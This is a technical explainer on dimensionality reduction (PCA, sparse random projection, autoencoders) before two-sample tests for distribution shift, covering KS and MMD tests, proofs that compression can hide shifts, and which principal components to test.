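# PCA, random projections and autoencoders as reductions before testing for distribution shift

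## Why are inputs compressed before they are tested for shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build and check a machine-learning model and the inputs it receives later. To look for shift, engineers compare a reference sample of inputs known to be normal with a target sample of recent inputs. They use a two-sample test, a statistical procedure for judging whether two samples come from the same distribution. These tests work poorly on inputs made up of thousands of numbers, such as photographs or medical scans, so monitoring systems often compress each input to a few dozen numbers first. Four compression methods recur in the research literature: principal component analysis, sparse random projection, trained autoencoders and untrained autoencoders. The choice of method affects which shifts a monitor can find.

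*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied a classifier that predicts 14 findings from a chest X-ray. It used 239,235 radiographs from before and after the arrival of COVID-19 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Counting such a classifier's mistakes is often impractical because a diagnosis may take days, weeks or months to arrive, and paying people to label the images can cost too much. Counting mistakes also would not have revealed the shift here, because the classifier's average score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones hardly changed during the first wave, even though the patients had changed. A two-sample test on compressed images and classifier outputs did detect the change, with some delay.

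Accuracy monitoring can fail completely when true outcomes arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation in which a mental-health classifier handles 300 cases a day and an alarm monitors its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right. The alarm fired soon after performance began to decline when true outcomes were available immediately, and several steps late when they took a week. With delays of months to years, which are realistic in mental health, it never fired during the simulation.

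A two-sample test needs no outcomes. Write P for the distribution of reference inputs and Q for the distribution of recent ones. The test weighs two hypotheses:

$$H_0: P = Q \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: P \neq Q.$$

The test's output is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if P = Q. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a level α, usually 0.05. This level is meant to cap the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of an alarm when there is no shift. Power, the probability of an alarm when there is a shift, has no guaranteed level and depends on the size of the shift, the number of inputs and the compression. A monitor may therefore miss a shift just because it has too few inputs. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, samples of 500 images never brought the p-value below 0.1, while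 samples of 4,000 brought it below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%.

### The pipeline

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) set out the procedure that most later work follows and benchmarked its variants. An engineer first fits a reduction, a fixed map from the D numbers of an input to K numbers, with K much smaller than D. For the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, D is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and they used K = 32. The engineer then applies the map to both samples, runs a two-sample test on the reduced data, and compares the p-value with α.

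The four reductions differ in where the map comes from:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of training inputs varies most, and keeps each input's coordinates along the first K of them.
- Sparse random projection (SRP) multiplies the input by a matrix of random weights, most of them zero.
- A trained autoencoder (TAE) is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that rebuilds it, which engineers train together to make the rebuilding error small; the encoder's output is the reduced data.
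- An untrained autoencoder (UAE) is the same encoder with its random starting weights.

All four maps send many different inputs to the same K numbers, so some shifts leave the reduced data exactly as they were.

An alarm from the shift test means only that the inputs have changed, so it is a reason to collect some labels and check the classifier's performance. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that cannot affect the classifiers' outputs. A test on 64 principal components raised an alarm in all six interventions, though every prediction stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places.

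### Two tests for the reduced data

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single variable. It takes the cumulative distribution of each sample (the fraction of values at or below z, for every z) and measures the largest gap between them:

$$Z = \sup_z \, |F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{target}}(z)|.$$

Z has a known distribution when P = Q, so the p-value can be calculated from a formula. Testing each of K reduced coordinates gives K p-values. With 32 independent p-values, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever any of them fell below 0.05 would do so about 81% of the time when there was no shift. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to α/K, here 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. The chance of any false alarm is then at most K × α/K = α, even if the coordinates are dependent.

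That generality reduces power when the coordinates are correlated, because the true false-alarm rate then falls below α. The rate drops to α/K in the extreme case of K identical coordinates. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, recover some of the lost power by running the detector 100 times on random splits of the reference data and setting the threshold at the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values.

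Whatever the threshold, tests of single coordinates also cannot detect a change in how coordinates relate to each other if each one keeps its own distribution. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, ran tests on artificial data streams in which the features kept their distribution and only the link between features and class changed. Even with the class included among the columns, KS tests on single columns missed every shift in two of the five families of streams. Tests on the columns jointly, or on random mixtures of them, detected the shift in all five. After a reduction, tests of single coordinates may still detect such a change, because each reduced coordinate mixes many inputs, and a change in the relation between two pixels can alter the distribution of a mixture.

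The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test compares all K coordinates at once. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is large when two points are close; the usual choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), with the bandwidth σ set from the median distance between points. For n reference points x and m target points y, the statistic is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the target sample, minus twice the average similarity across them:

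$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

With this type of kernel, the population MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so MMD responds to changes in the correlations between coordinates as well as to changes in single coordinates.

A permutation test turns the statistic into a p-value. The computer pools the two samples, shuffles them, calls the first n points "reference" and the rest "target", and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this B times. If b of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, then, as English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, write it,

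$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

If P = Q, the true division into old and new is one random division among many, so its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below α at any sample size. Badea and colleagues used 999 shuffles of 200 reference and 200 recent images, so their smallest possible p-value was 1/1,000.

### Why not test the raw inputs?

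Inputs are compressed mainly because tests for shift can lose power in high dimensions. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) drew samples from two Gaussian distributions whose means differed by 1 in a single coordinate, then added coordinates that did not differ. The power of the MMD test fell as the dimension grew, for every bandwidth they tried. Some earlier simulations had suggested otherwise because they moved the mean in every coordinate, so the total difference between the distributions grew with the dimension and masked the loss. A theorem that the error in estimating MMD does not depend on dimension had added to the confusion, but it is consistent with a loss of power because the MMD itself can shrink until the error hides it. Reddi and colleagues relied mostly on simulations and left a full proof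 to later work.

If each of D coordinates has a variance of 1, the squared distance between two points from the same distribution averages 2D, with a standard deviation of √(8D). If the points come from different distributions, the average is 2D + 1. The only evidence of shift is this difference of 1, while the standard deviation is 16 with 32 coordinates and about 157 with 3,072.

Reducing each input to 32 numbers removes most of the noise, which helps the test if the shifted coordinate survives. If the reduction drops that coordinate, the test cannot detect the shift. Choosing a reduction therefore means guessing where shifts will occur. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, describe the same trade-off for kernels. With a limited sample, a kernel that ignores unimportant features can have more power than one that responds to every possible difference.

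Saving computation is a weaker reason to compress inputs than it first appears, because approximating the kernel helps more for large samples. MMD compares every pair of points, and each comparison takes time proportional to the input dimension D, so the computation grows as n²D for n points. Permutations add more, which motivated *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022). Going from 3,072 numbers to 32 makes each comparison about 96 times faster but leaves the number of pairs unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues stopped their kernel tests at 1,000 target inputs even on reduced data. At the online retailer Trendyol, Pullu and colleagues tested a table with 137.5 million rows and only 11 columns, and still had to limit the exact MMD test to 3,000 rows per sample. That test took about 36 seconds at each position in the stream, while an approximation based on random features took under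 3 seconds on full blocks of about 2.75 million rows.

KS tests scale well with the number of inputs, but raw image data requires one test per pixel. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of the Alibi Detect software library, gives the example of a 200 × 200 greyscale image, which has 40,000 dimensions; the Bonferroni threshold would be about one in a million. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.05/3,072 ≈ 0.000016. Pullu and colleagues write that power degrades rapidly under this correction as the number of dimensions rises, which seems too strong for a shift concentrated in one pixel. The p-value of a KS test is roughly 2·exp(−2Z²nm/(n + m)), so with 1,000 inputs in each sample the gap Z must reach about 0.085 when there are 32 tests and 0.108 when there are 3,072. Detecting a given gap therefore takes about 64% more data, a substantial but manageable increase. The correction reduces power far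 more when a shift is spread thinly, as when the whole image brightens slightly. Each pixel's change may then be too small to reach the threshold, but a reduction that adds up many pixels can combine these changes into one large change.

### Which data may fit the reduction?

The cap on false alarms holds for a single test on independent inputs. A monitor that runs a test every week at α = 0.05 will give two or three false alarms a year on average. Successive video frames and repeated scans of one patient are not independent. Even a single test on independent inputs can exceed the cap if the data used to fit the reduction are poorly chosen.

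A reduction that does not depend on either of the tested samples leaves a valid test's false-alarm rate intact, because if P = Q, the reduced distributions are equal too. A poor reduction only lowers the test's power. Sparse random projections and untrained autoencoders meet this condition because their weights are random. PCA and trained autoencoders meet it if engineers fit them on separate data. Rabanser and colleagues fitted them on a training set and ran the tests on validation and test sets. Seldon calls it customary to draw two disjoint sets of normal data, one for fitting and one to serve as the reference sample.

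Fitting the reduction on the reference sample and then testing that same sample against new inputs can make the reduction treat old and new points differently even when P = Q. PCA picks the directions along which the fitted points vary most, and these depend partly on chance features of that sample. New points from the same distribution therefore tend to vary slightly less along those directions, and a test can detect this difference even though there is no shift. The effect should be slight when there are thousands of points for each retained direction. An overfitted autoencoder is the worst case, because it can memorise its training images and give them codes unlike those of new images from the same source. Collecting more new inputs does not help, because it gives the test more power to detect the artefact.

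A permutation test does not solve this problem either. It relies on old and new points being interchangeable when P = Q, and they no longer are if the reduction was fitted only to the old points.

Badea and colleagues took a mild form of this shortcut and acknowledged it. They fitted 64 principal components on 2,000 reference images, then drew the 200 reference images for each test from the same 2,000. As a check, they ran the whole pipeline on clean images. For each model, 30 runs compared two groups from the reference pool, and another 30 compared reference images with test images not used to fit PCA. Only the second comparison can expose the problem, because in the first, both groups come from the images used to fit PCA. At α = 0.05, 30 runs should give one or two false alarms, so the check could reveal a gross failure but not a false-alarm rate of, say, 8%.

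When there is too little reference data to set some aside for fitting the reduction, engineers can fit it on the pooled reference and target samples. Biggs and colleagues build on a theorem that a permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate for any statistic, provided the whole statistic is recalculated for every shuffle. If the fit uses the division into reference and target samples, it is part of the statistic and must be repeated each time. With 999 shuffles, that means training 999 more autoencoders for one check. The refitted statistics may also differ so much in scale that the test loses power.

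It takes less computation to fit the reduction once on the pooled sample, without labels for which sample each point came from. Shuffling does not change the pool, so the fit is the same for every shuffle. Biggs and colleagues name autoencoders among the methods this permits, and the same argument justifies setting the MMD bandwidth from the pooled median distance. The argument also extends to KS tests, whose statistic depends only on the order in which old and new values fall. A running monitor, however, needs a new fit for every new target sample, so the K numbers the reduction produces do not mean the same thing from one week to the next.

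Methods that learn to tell the two samples apart need more care. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) explains that if someone picks the kernel that best separates the samples and then tests it on the same points, the test rejects P = Q far too often. The usual remedy is to choose the kernel on one part of the data and test on the rest. A domain classifier, a network trained to distinguish reference inputs from target inputs, has the same problem. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) describes two ways to calibrate one. The first keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the held-out half, and the second shuffles everything and retrains each time. Splitting uses up recent inputs, which are often scarce. PCA, SRP and both kinds of autoencoder need no recent inputs for fitting, so an engineer with a long record of normal data can fit the reduction on part of it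 and use the whole target sample in the test.

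## When does compression make a real shift undetectable?

A shift is undetectable after a reduction if it only moves probability among inputs that the reduction sends to the same output. Suppose images have two pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), and the reduction adds the two pixels. In the reference data all four possible images are equally common, so the sum is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. Then the share of images that are (1, 0) rises from 1/4 to 3/8, and the share that are (0, 1) falls from 1/4 to 1/8. The left pixel is now bright in 5/8 of images, up from 1/2. A test on the pixels could detect this shift with enough images, but a test on the sums could not, because both images have the sum 1 and the distribution of sums is unchanged.

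### Why such shifts almost always exist

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) studied detectors that judge one input at a time by a single score, such as the probability that a generative model assigns to an image. They proved that nearly every such score has shifts it cannot detect. The same construction works for two-sample tests and for a reduction R that turns an input x into K numbers, z = R(x).

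1. Split the reference distribution P into two stages. Drawing x from P is the same as drawing z from its distribution p(z), then drawing x from p(x | z), the distribution of inputs that share the output z.
2. For each z, divide the inputs that share it into two groups, A and B. Both groups must have positive probability given z, at least for a set of outputs z that itself has positive probability.
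3. Pick a number λ between 0 and 1. Multiply the probability of every input in A by λ, leave B alone, and rescale so that the total is 1:

$$q(x \mid z) = \frac{\lambda\, p(x \mid z)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in A] + p(x \mid z)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in B]}{\lambda\, P(A \mid z) + P(B \mid z)}.$$

4. Define the shifted distribution Q by drawing z from the old p(z) and then x from the new q(x | z).

Q differs from P because the inputs in A have become rarer, but z has the distribution p(z) under both. (In the two-pixel example, A contains only the image (0, 1), and λ is 1/3.) Suppose we draw n reference inputs and m target inputs independently. After the reduction, the n + m points have the same joint distribution as they would without a shift. A test on the reduced data uses only these points and perhaps some random shuffles, so it raises an alarm exactly as often as it would without a shift, which means its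 power equals its false-alarm rate. More data cannot help, although an MMD test on the raw inputs would detect any shift with enough data.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the result. If step 3 shrinks group B instead of group A, it gives another distribution that differs from both P and Q but has the same reduced distribution, and every value of λ gives a new one. The paper presents this as a weakness of detectors that use a single score, and proposes a detector that computes many statistics. Extra outputs help because fewer inputs then share the same output. But the proof doesn't require z to be a single number, so moving from 1 output to 32 makes fewer shifts undetectable but doesn't eliminate them all.

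The condition in step 2 could fail. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and 32 numbers might be enough to distinguish nearly all of them. If no two real photographs share an output, there is nothing to reweight. A one-to-one map also leaves the difference between two distributions unchanged, as *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) notes.

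A shift can move inputs to places where there were no reference inputs without changing the reduced outputs. With a linear reduction W, adding the same vector v to every input changes no output if Wv = 0. For 3,072 pixel values and 32 outputs, these vectors form a space of at least 3,040 dimensions. Autoencoders are not linear, but they are continuous, and any continuous map from D numbers to fewer than D gives some different inputs the same output.

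Zhang and colleagues conclude that every test statistic gives up power against some shifts to gain it against others, so a ranking of statistics means little unless we specify which shifts matter. Reductions involve the same tradeoff, so ranking them has the same limitation.

### Compression never increases a difference

Most reductions lose only part of a shift. The data-processing inequality covers these cases too. Measure the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, the largest gap in the probability they give to any one set of inputs:

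$$d(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Any set of reduced values has the same probability as the set of inputs that the reduction maps into it. The largest gap in probability after the reduction is therefore taken over only some of the sets of inputs, so it cannot exceed the largest gap over all of them. *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (2020) states this inequality for random maps as well, and *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) gives it for a family of measures of difference. That family includes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of one distribution's probabilities to the other's.

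Total variation also limits what a test can do. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that it fixes the error of the best possible rule for deciding between two distributions. For a shift monitor there is a simple version. Start with a target sample from P and replace its m inputs one by one with inputs from Q. Each replacement changes the probability of an alarm by at most d, the distance between the two reduced distributions, so

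$$\text{power} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + m \cdot d.$$

If a reduction leaves a total variation distance of 0.0001 between the reference and recent distributions, no test with 500 recent inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5% can have more than 10% power.

### How much of a mean shift survives?

For linear reductions of Gaussian data there is an exact formula. Suppose a shift moves the mean of the inputs by δ and leaves their covariance matrix Σ alone. After a reduction W, the means differ by Wδ and the covariance is WΣWᵀ. The retained signal is

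$$S_W = (W\delta)^\top (W \Sigma W^\top)^{-1} (W\delta).$$

*A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright, 2011) uses this quantity, which is twice the KL divergence between the two reduced distributions, to predict the power of a test on randomly projected data.

Along any single direction, the size of the shift can be measured as the squared ratio of the distance between the two means to the standard deviation. The retained signal is the largest value of this measure among the directions that W keeps. The full signal, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, is the largest value among all directions in the input space. Restricting the directions cannot increase the maximum, so the retained signal never exceeds the full signal. If Wδ = 0, the retained signal is zero and the two reduced distributions are identical.

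An example with three independent variables, with variances 100, 25 and 1, shows how much detectability depends on the reduction. A shift of 20 in the first variable has signal 20²/100 = 4, and a shift of 2 in the third has signal 2²/1 = 4. By this measure, the two shifts are equally detectable without reduction.

| Reduction | Share of variance kept | Signal kept from (20, 0, 0) | Signal kept from (0, 0, 2) |
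|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| Two leading components | 99.2% | 4 | 0 |
| Trailing component | 0.8% | 0 | 4 |
| Direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 33.3% | 3.17 | 0.03 |

The last row follows from the formula with a single direction. The variance along (1, 1, 1)/√3 is 126/3 = 42. The first shift moves the mean by 20/√3 along this direction, which gives (400/3)/42 ≈ 3.17. The second moves it by 2/√3, which gives (4/3)/42 ≈ 0.03.

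The two leading components keep nearly all the variance but lose the second shift completely, so a test on them can't detect it with any number of inputs. The diagonal direction keeps a trace of the shift. To reach 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on one number with known variance needs about 15.7/S inputs in each sample, where S is the retained signal. That is about 4 inputs for the trailing component and about 500 for the diagonal direction.

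The retained signal measures only changes in the mean. If a shift changes the covariance but not the mean, this formula gives a signal of zero, though a KS or MMD test may still detect the shift, provided WΣWᵀ also changes.

### Why dropping dimensions can still help

A reduction can only lose signal, but it also removes noise. Lopes and colleagues describe this as a competition between the dimension of the data and the distance between the two distributions, both of which fall when the data is reduced.

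A sum-of-squares test makes the trade-off explicit. Take n inputs in each sample and suppose the covariance is known. Rescale the K reduced coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Then take the difference between the two sample means, square it in each coordinate, add up the squares and multiply by n/2. Without a shift, this statistic has mean K and standard deviation √(2K). A shift raises the mean by (n/2)·S_W. Measured in standard deviations, the rise is

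$$\text{detectability} \approx \frac{(n/2)\, S_W}{\sqrt{2K}}.$$

Reducing the data from D dimensions to K therefore helps if it keeps more than a fraction √(K/D) of the signal. Going from 3,072 dimensions to 32, for example, helps if it keeps more than about 10% of the signal.

Suppose each sample has 500 inputs and the full signal is 0.2, so the means are 0.45 standard deviations apart along the best direction. The test has about 16% power on all 3,072 dimensions and about 99% on 32 dimensions that keep the whole signal. If the 32 dimensions keep half the signal, power is still about 80%, and if they keep a tenth, it is 16% again. If they keep none, power is 5%, the false-alarm rate. A reduction can therefore lose much of the signal and still increase power. However, if the noise is equal in every direction, random projections keep on average only K/D of the signal, here 32/3,072, or about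 1%.

Tests that join similar points into a graph and count its links can also lose power in high dimensions, like this test and the MMD test in the simulations of Reddi and colleagues. *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data* (2013) reports simulations with Gaussian data in 2 to 100 dimensions, in which these graph-based tests slowly lost power as the dimension grew and the distance between the means stayed fixed.

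The case for reducing is stronger when the covariance is unknown. Hotelling's T² test, the classical multivariate test for a difference in means, estimates the covariance from the data. It does not work when there are more dimensions than inputs, and works badly when there are almost as many. In the large-sample formula of Lopes and colleagues, estimating the covariance multiplies detectability by about √(1 − K/N), where K is the number of dimensions and N is the total number of inputs in both samples. With 1,000 inputs, this reduces detectability by under 2% for 32 dimensions and by 68% for 900.

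A dimension that does not shift may still be worth keeping. Take two variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and shift the mean of the first by 1. The first variable alone has a signal of 1. The pair has a signal of 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3, because the second variable predicts most of the noise in the first. This is why the result in *More power via graph-structured tests for differential expression of gene networks* (Jacob, Neuvial and Dudoit, 2012), that filtering raises the power of Hotelling's test, assumes that the dropped components have no mean shift and are uncorrelated with the ones that remain. When the signal is concentrated, very few variables may be enough. *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling's T²-test* (Perlman, 2019) examines tests on only one or two variables and suggests that they may lose no power in some cases.

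Classification has the same apparent conflict with the data-processing inequality. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) considered two Gaussian classes and a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class average, estimated from training data. If the true averages were known, no processing of the inputs could improve the classifier. With any finite training set that has equal numbers from each class, a linear reduction that preserves the distance between the classes lowers the approximate error rate, because the classifier no longer has to estimate the averages in dimensions that don't help separate the classes. For 100 training examples per class and class averages four noise standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of about 18% in 3,072 dimensions and 2.6% in 32, compared with 2.3% for a classifier that knows the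 true averages.

They also show that such a reduction can be learned from unlabelled data. Their data contain both classes, so the direction that separates the classes adds to the variance and can be found without labels. A shift monitor's reference sample contains only the old distribution and may contain no information about the direction of the shift, so the engineer has to guess which directions to keep. *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests* (2026) analyses the loss from such a guess for a test that learns the direction of a shift within a subspace chosen before anyone sees the data. The loss consists of the signal that the subspace misses and the error in learning the direction, which depends on the dimension of the subspace and not on that of the full input.

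The useful range of dimensions can be narrow. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) corrects classifiers for shift by estimating density ratios, which compare how common each input is in recent data and in reference data. The estimates collapsed on the classifiers' full internal representations. PCA to 32 dimensions fixed this for a shift over time and recovered 33 and 21 percentage points of coverage, the share of cases in which the corrected system's set of answers includes the right one. The estimates collapsed again at 64 to 128 dimensions. Dimension cannot be the whole explanation, since two classifiers with the same architecture and 768 dimensions behaved differently.

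### Are undetectable shifts rare in practice?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that anyone can construct a shift that their reductions miss. They speculated that such shifts "may be exceedingly unlikely" outside adversarial settings, and said they were not offering a defence against attackers.

A linear reduction W removes a mean shift δ completely only if δ satisfies all K equations in Wδ = 0. If the shift's direction is drawn from any continuous distribution, this happens with probability zero. Lopes and colleagues make the matching point about random reductions, that a matrix of Gaussian weights has probability zero of completely removing a given shift.

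Many real shifts are confined to a few pixels, so their directions do not follow a continuous distribution over all directions. Suppose the corner of every reference scan is black, and a new scanner prints a marker there. A pixel that never varies has zero covariance with every other pixel, so every principal component with positive variance gives it zero weight. The marker is then exactly undetectable after PCA, although a test on that one pixel would find it from a handful of scans. Sparse random projections can also miss a change in a single pixel, because most of their weights are zero.

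Shifts that the reduction almost erases are a much bigger problem than shifts it erases completely. With 32 dimensions and 1,000 inputs in each sample, the sum-of-squares test has only about 13% power at a retained signal of 0.008, however large the shift was before the reduction. Jaziri and colleagues give an everyday example for neural networks, in which adding a few black pixels makes an image plainly abnormal but barely changes the network's internal representation or its output.

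Some ordinary shifts were rarely detected in experiments by Rabanser and colleagues. They added weak Gaussian noise to images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. KS tests on the outputs of a label classifier detected the noise in 10% of runs, even with 10,000 target images. MMD tests on the codes of an untrained autoencoder detected it in 7% of runs with 1,000 images. These were the best reductions for each kind of test. The rates average over two datasets, three proportions of affected images and five random splits, so they represent 3 and 2 runs out of 30, where false alarms alone would give one or two. Removing some or all of the images of one class was also hard to detect. Tests on the untrained autoencoder's codes detected it in 30% of runs with 1,000 images.

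These figures alone do not show that compression hid the shifts, because a test on the raw pixels might have missed them too. But the three-variable example shows how compression can make an easily detected shift very hard to detect. If a slightly worse sensor adds independent noise with variance 1 to each variable, the variances go from 100, 25 and 1 to 101, 26 and 2. A comparison of variances reaches 80% power with about 65 inputs per sample on the third variable, about 20,000 on the second and more than 300,000 on the first. Keeping only the two leading components, which hold 99.2% of the variance, would remove the only variable on which the noise is easy to detect.

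## Which shifts does PCA keep, and which components should be tested?

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which normal inputs vary most. The usual practice, which Rabanser and colleagues followed, is to test these leading components and drop the rest. Kuncheva and Faithfull (2014), in *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data*, instead dropped the leading components and tested the trailing ones. They recommended this approach, arguing that a change is easier to see where normal inputs hardly vary.

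Both approaches fit PCA to n training inputs in the same way and differ only in the last step:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average training input from every input.
2. Optionally, standardise each variable by dividing it by its standard deviation.
3. Compute the covariance matrix C of the result and find its eigenvectors, the perpendicular unit directions v_j that satisfy Cv_j = λ_j v_j. Number them from the largest λ to the smallest.
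4. Choose K of the D directions. For a new input x, centred and scaled like the training data, the reduced coordinates are y_j = v_jᵀx.

The number λ_j is the variance of the training data along v_j, and the training data's coordinates along different v_j are uncorrelated. With all D components, PCA only rotates the axes and loses no information, so a shift can disappear only in step 4.

Engineers often choose K by the share of variance explained, which is the sum of the chosen λs divided by the sum of all λs. Kuncheva and Faithfull give an example with four components whose variances are 12, 8, 5 and 2. The first three explain 93% of the variance, so the usual rule with a 90% target keeps those three, while their rule discards them and tests the fourth.

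Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the retained signal of a mean shift δ is a sum with one term for each chosen component:

$$S = \sum_{j \text{ chosen}} \frac{(v_j^\top \delta)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Goldenberg and Webb (2020), in *PCA-based drift and shift quantification framework for multidimensional data*, used the same sum over all components to generate Gaussian samples a known distance apart. A component contributes a lot to the sum if the shift moves far along it or if its normal variance is small. Since the shift isn't known in advance, people usually keep the components with the largest variance, even though a larger variance makes a component's contribution smaller for a given shift.

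### How scaling changes the result

The components that PCA finds depend on the units of the variables. In the earlier example of three independent variables with variances 100, 25 and 1, recording the third variable in units twenty times smaller raises its variance to 400 and moves it from the last component to the first. The signal of a shift in that variable stays the same, because the shift grows by the same factor as the standard deviation. But a reduction to one component, which used to miss the shift completely, now keeps all of it.

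Standardising removes this dependence on units, which is why Tveten and Glad (2019), in *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections*, standardise their data first. PCA then ranks directions by correlation alone, and the leading components are patterns that many variables share. Standardising is less necessary for images, because pixels already have a common unit. It also gives a pixel that hardly ever varies, such as one near the edge of a handwritten-digit image, as much weight as a pixel in the middle. A pixel that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so it cannot be standardised and needs a separate test.

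Engineers can also rescale after the projection by dividing each y_j by √λ_j. This has no effect on KS tests of single coordinates, but it does affect the MMD test, which relies on distances between points. If two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, the second supplies only about 1% of the average squared distance. Without rescaling, an MMD test will therefore barely register shifts in the trailing components, even if the engineer keeps them.

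### Why variance explained is a poor guide

The share of variance that a reduction keeps is a poor guide to which shifts it keeps, as a two-by-two patch of pixels shows. In this example, each pixel has a variance of 1, and the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring pixels and 0.81 between diagonally opposite ones. The four principal components are then simple patterns. For each component, the table gives the signal from each of two mean shifts and the effect of adding independent noise with variance 0.01 to every pixel.

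| Component | Share of variance | Signal if all pixels rise by 1 | Signal if one pixel rises by 1 | Rise in variance from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness: all pixels together | 90.25% | 1.11 | 0.07 | 0.3% |
| Left pair against right pair | 4.75% | 0 | 1.32 | 5% |
| Top pair against bottom pair | 4.75% | 0 | 1.32 | 5% |
| Checkerboard: one diagonal against the other | 0.25% | 0 | 25 | 100% |

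The brightness component explains 90% of the variance. Keeping only that component retains all the signal from a shift that raises every pixel, but 0.25% of the signal from a shift that raises one pixel. Three components together explain 99.75% of the variance, but keeping only those three still loses about 90% of the signal from the one-pixel shift.

The share of variance explained describes the reference data, not the shift, so we can't infer from "80% of variance explained" what share of possible shifts the reduction keeps. If shifts were equally likely in every direction, 32 components out of 3,072 would keep on average about 1% of a shift's squared length, whether they explained 80% or 99% of the variance. They would keep an even smaller share of its signal, because shifts are harder to detect in directions with more variance, and the leading components have the most.

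### Which image changes fall where?

In larger images, too, nearby pixels tend to have similar values, so the leading components are smooth patterns such as overall brightness, a gradient from one side to the other, or a bright centre with dark edges. The trailing components alternate between bright and dark over a few pixels. A few leading components can explain most of the variance. Each example in Satimage, one of the datasets used by Kuncheva and Faithfull, is a 3 × 3 patch of a satellite picture in four spectral bands, which gives 36 numbers. On average, about four of the 36 components explained 95% of the variance.

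A change in exposure or lighting moves most pixels in the same direction, so it falls mainly in the leading components. Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, proved the two-variable case, in which an equal rise in two positively correlated variables lies entirely along the leading component. Changes in coarse layout, such as a scanner that now places the patient lower in the frame, also affect large areas, so much of the shift falls in the smooth leading components. They may also move sharp edges, which puts some of the shift in the trailing components.

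In discussing trailing components, Kuncheva and Faithfull had in mind equipment failures in which random noise replaces a signal or signals bleed into one another. In a camera, the equivalent of bleeding is a slight blur. If a tenth of each neighbouring pixel leaks into every pixel of the patch, the brightness variance stays the same, but the checkerboard variance falls by 64%. Fine texture fades, but the picture as a whole looks much the same.

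Broken correlations have a still larger effect. The checkerboard coordinate is nearly constant in normal data because each pixel can be predicted from the others. If one pixel starts to vary independently of the rest, with the same mean and variance as before, no test on single pixels could detect the change. However, the brightness variance falls by about a third, and the checkerboard variance rises fiftyfold, from 0.01 to about 0.5.

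Kuncheva and Faithfull also tried their method on a short video of an office in which somebody blocks the camera with a hand. They compared the first 50 frames with a sliding window of 25 frames. Their change score rose sharply while the camera was blocked, both with and without PCA, and the values with PCA were much larger. This is weak evidence about images, since the change was easy to detect and the inputs were only the average red, green and blue of each frame, which removed any change in texture before PCA was applied. A larger score also does not mean higher power unless it is larger relative to the score's normal variation.

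### The case for leading components

Leading components are often easier to estimate. PCA has to learn its directions from a finite sample, and Tveten and Glad cite a standard result for the error. For Gaussian data, the expected squared distance between the estimated and the true direction is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\neq j}\frac{\lambda_j\,\lambda_k}{(\lambda_j-\lambda_k)^2}.$$

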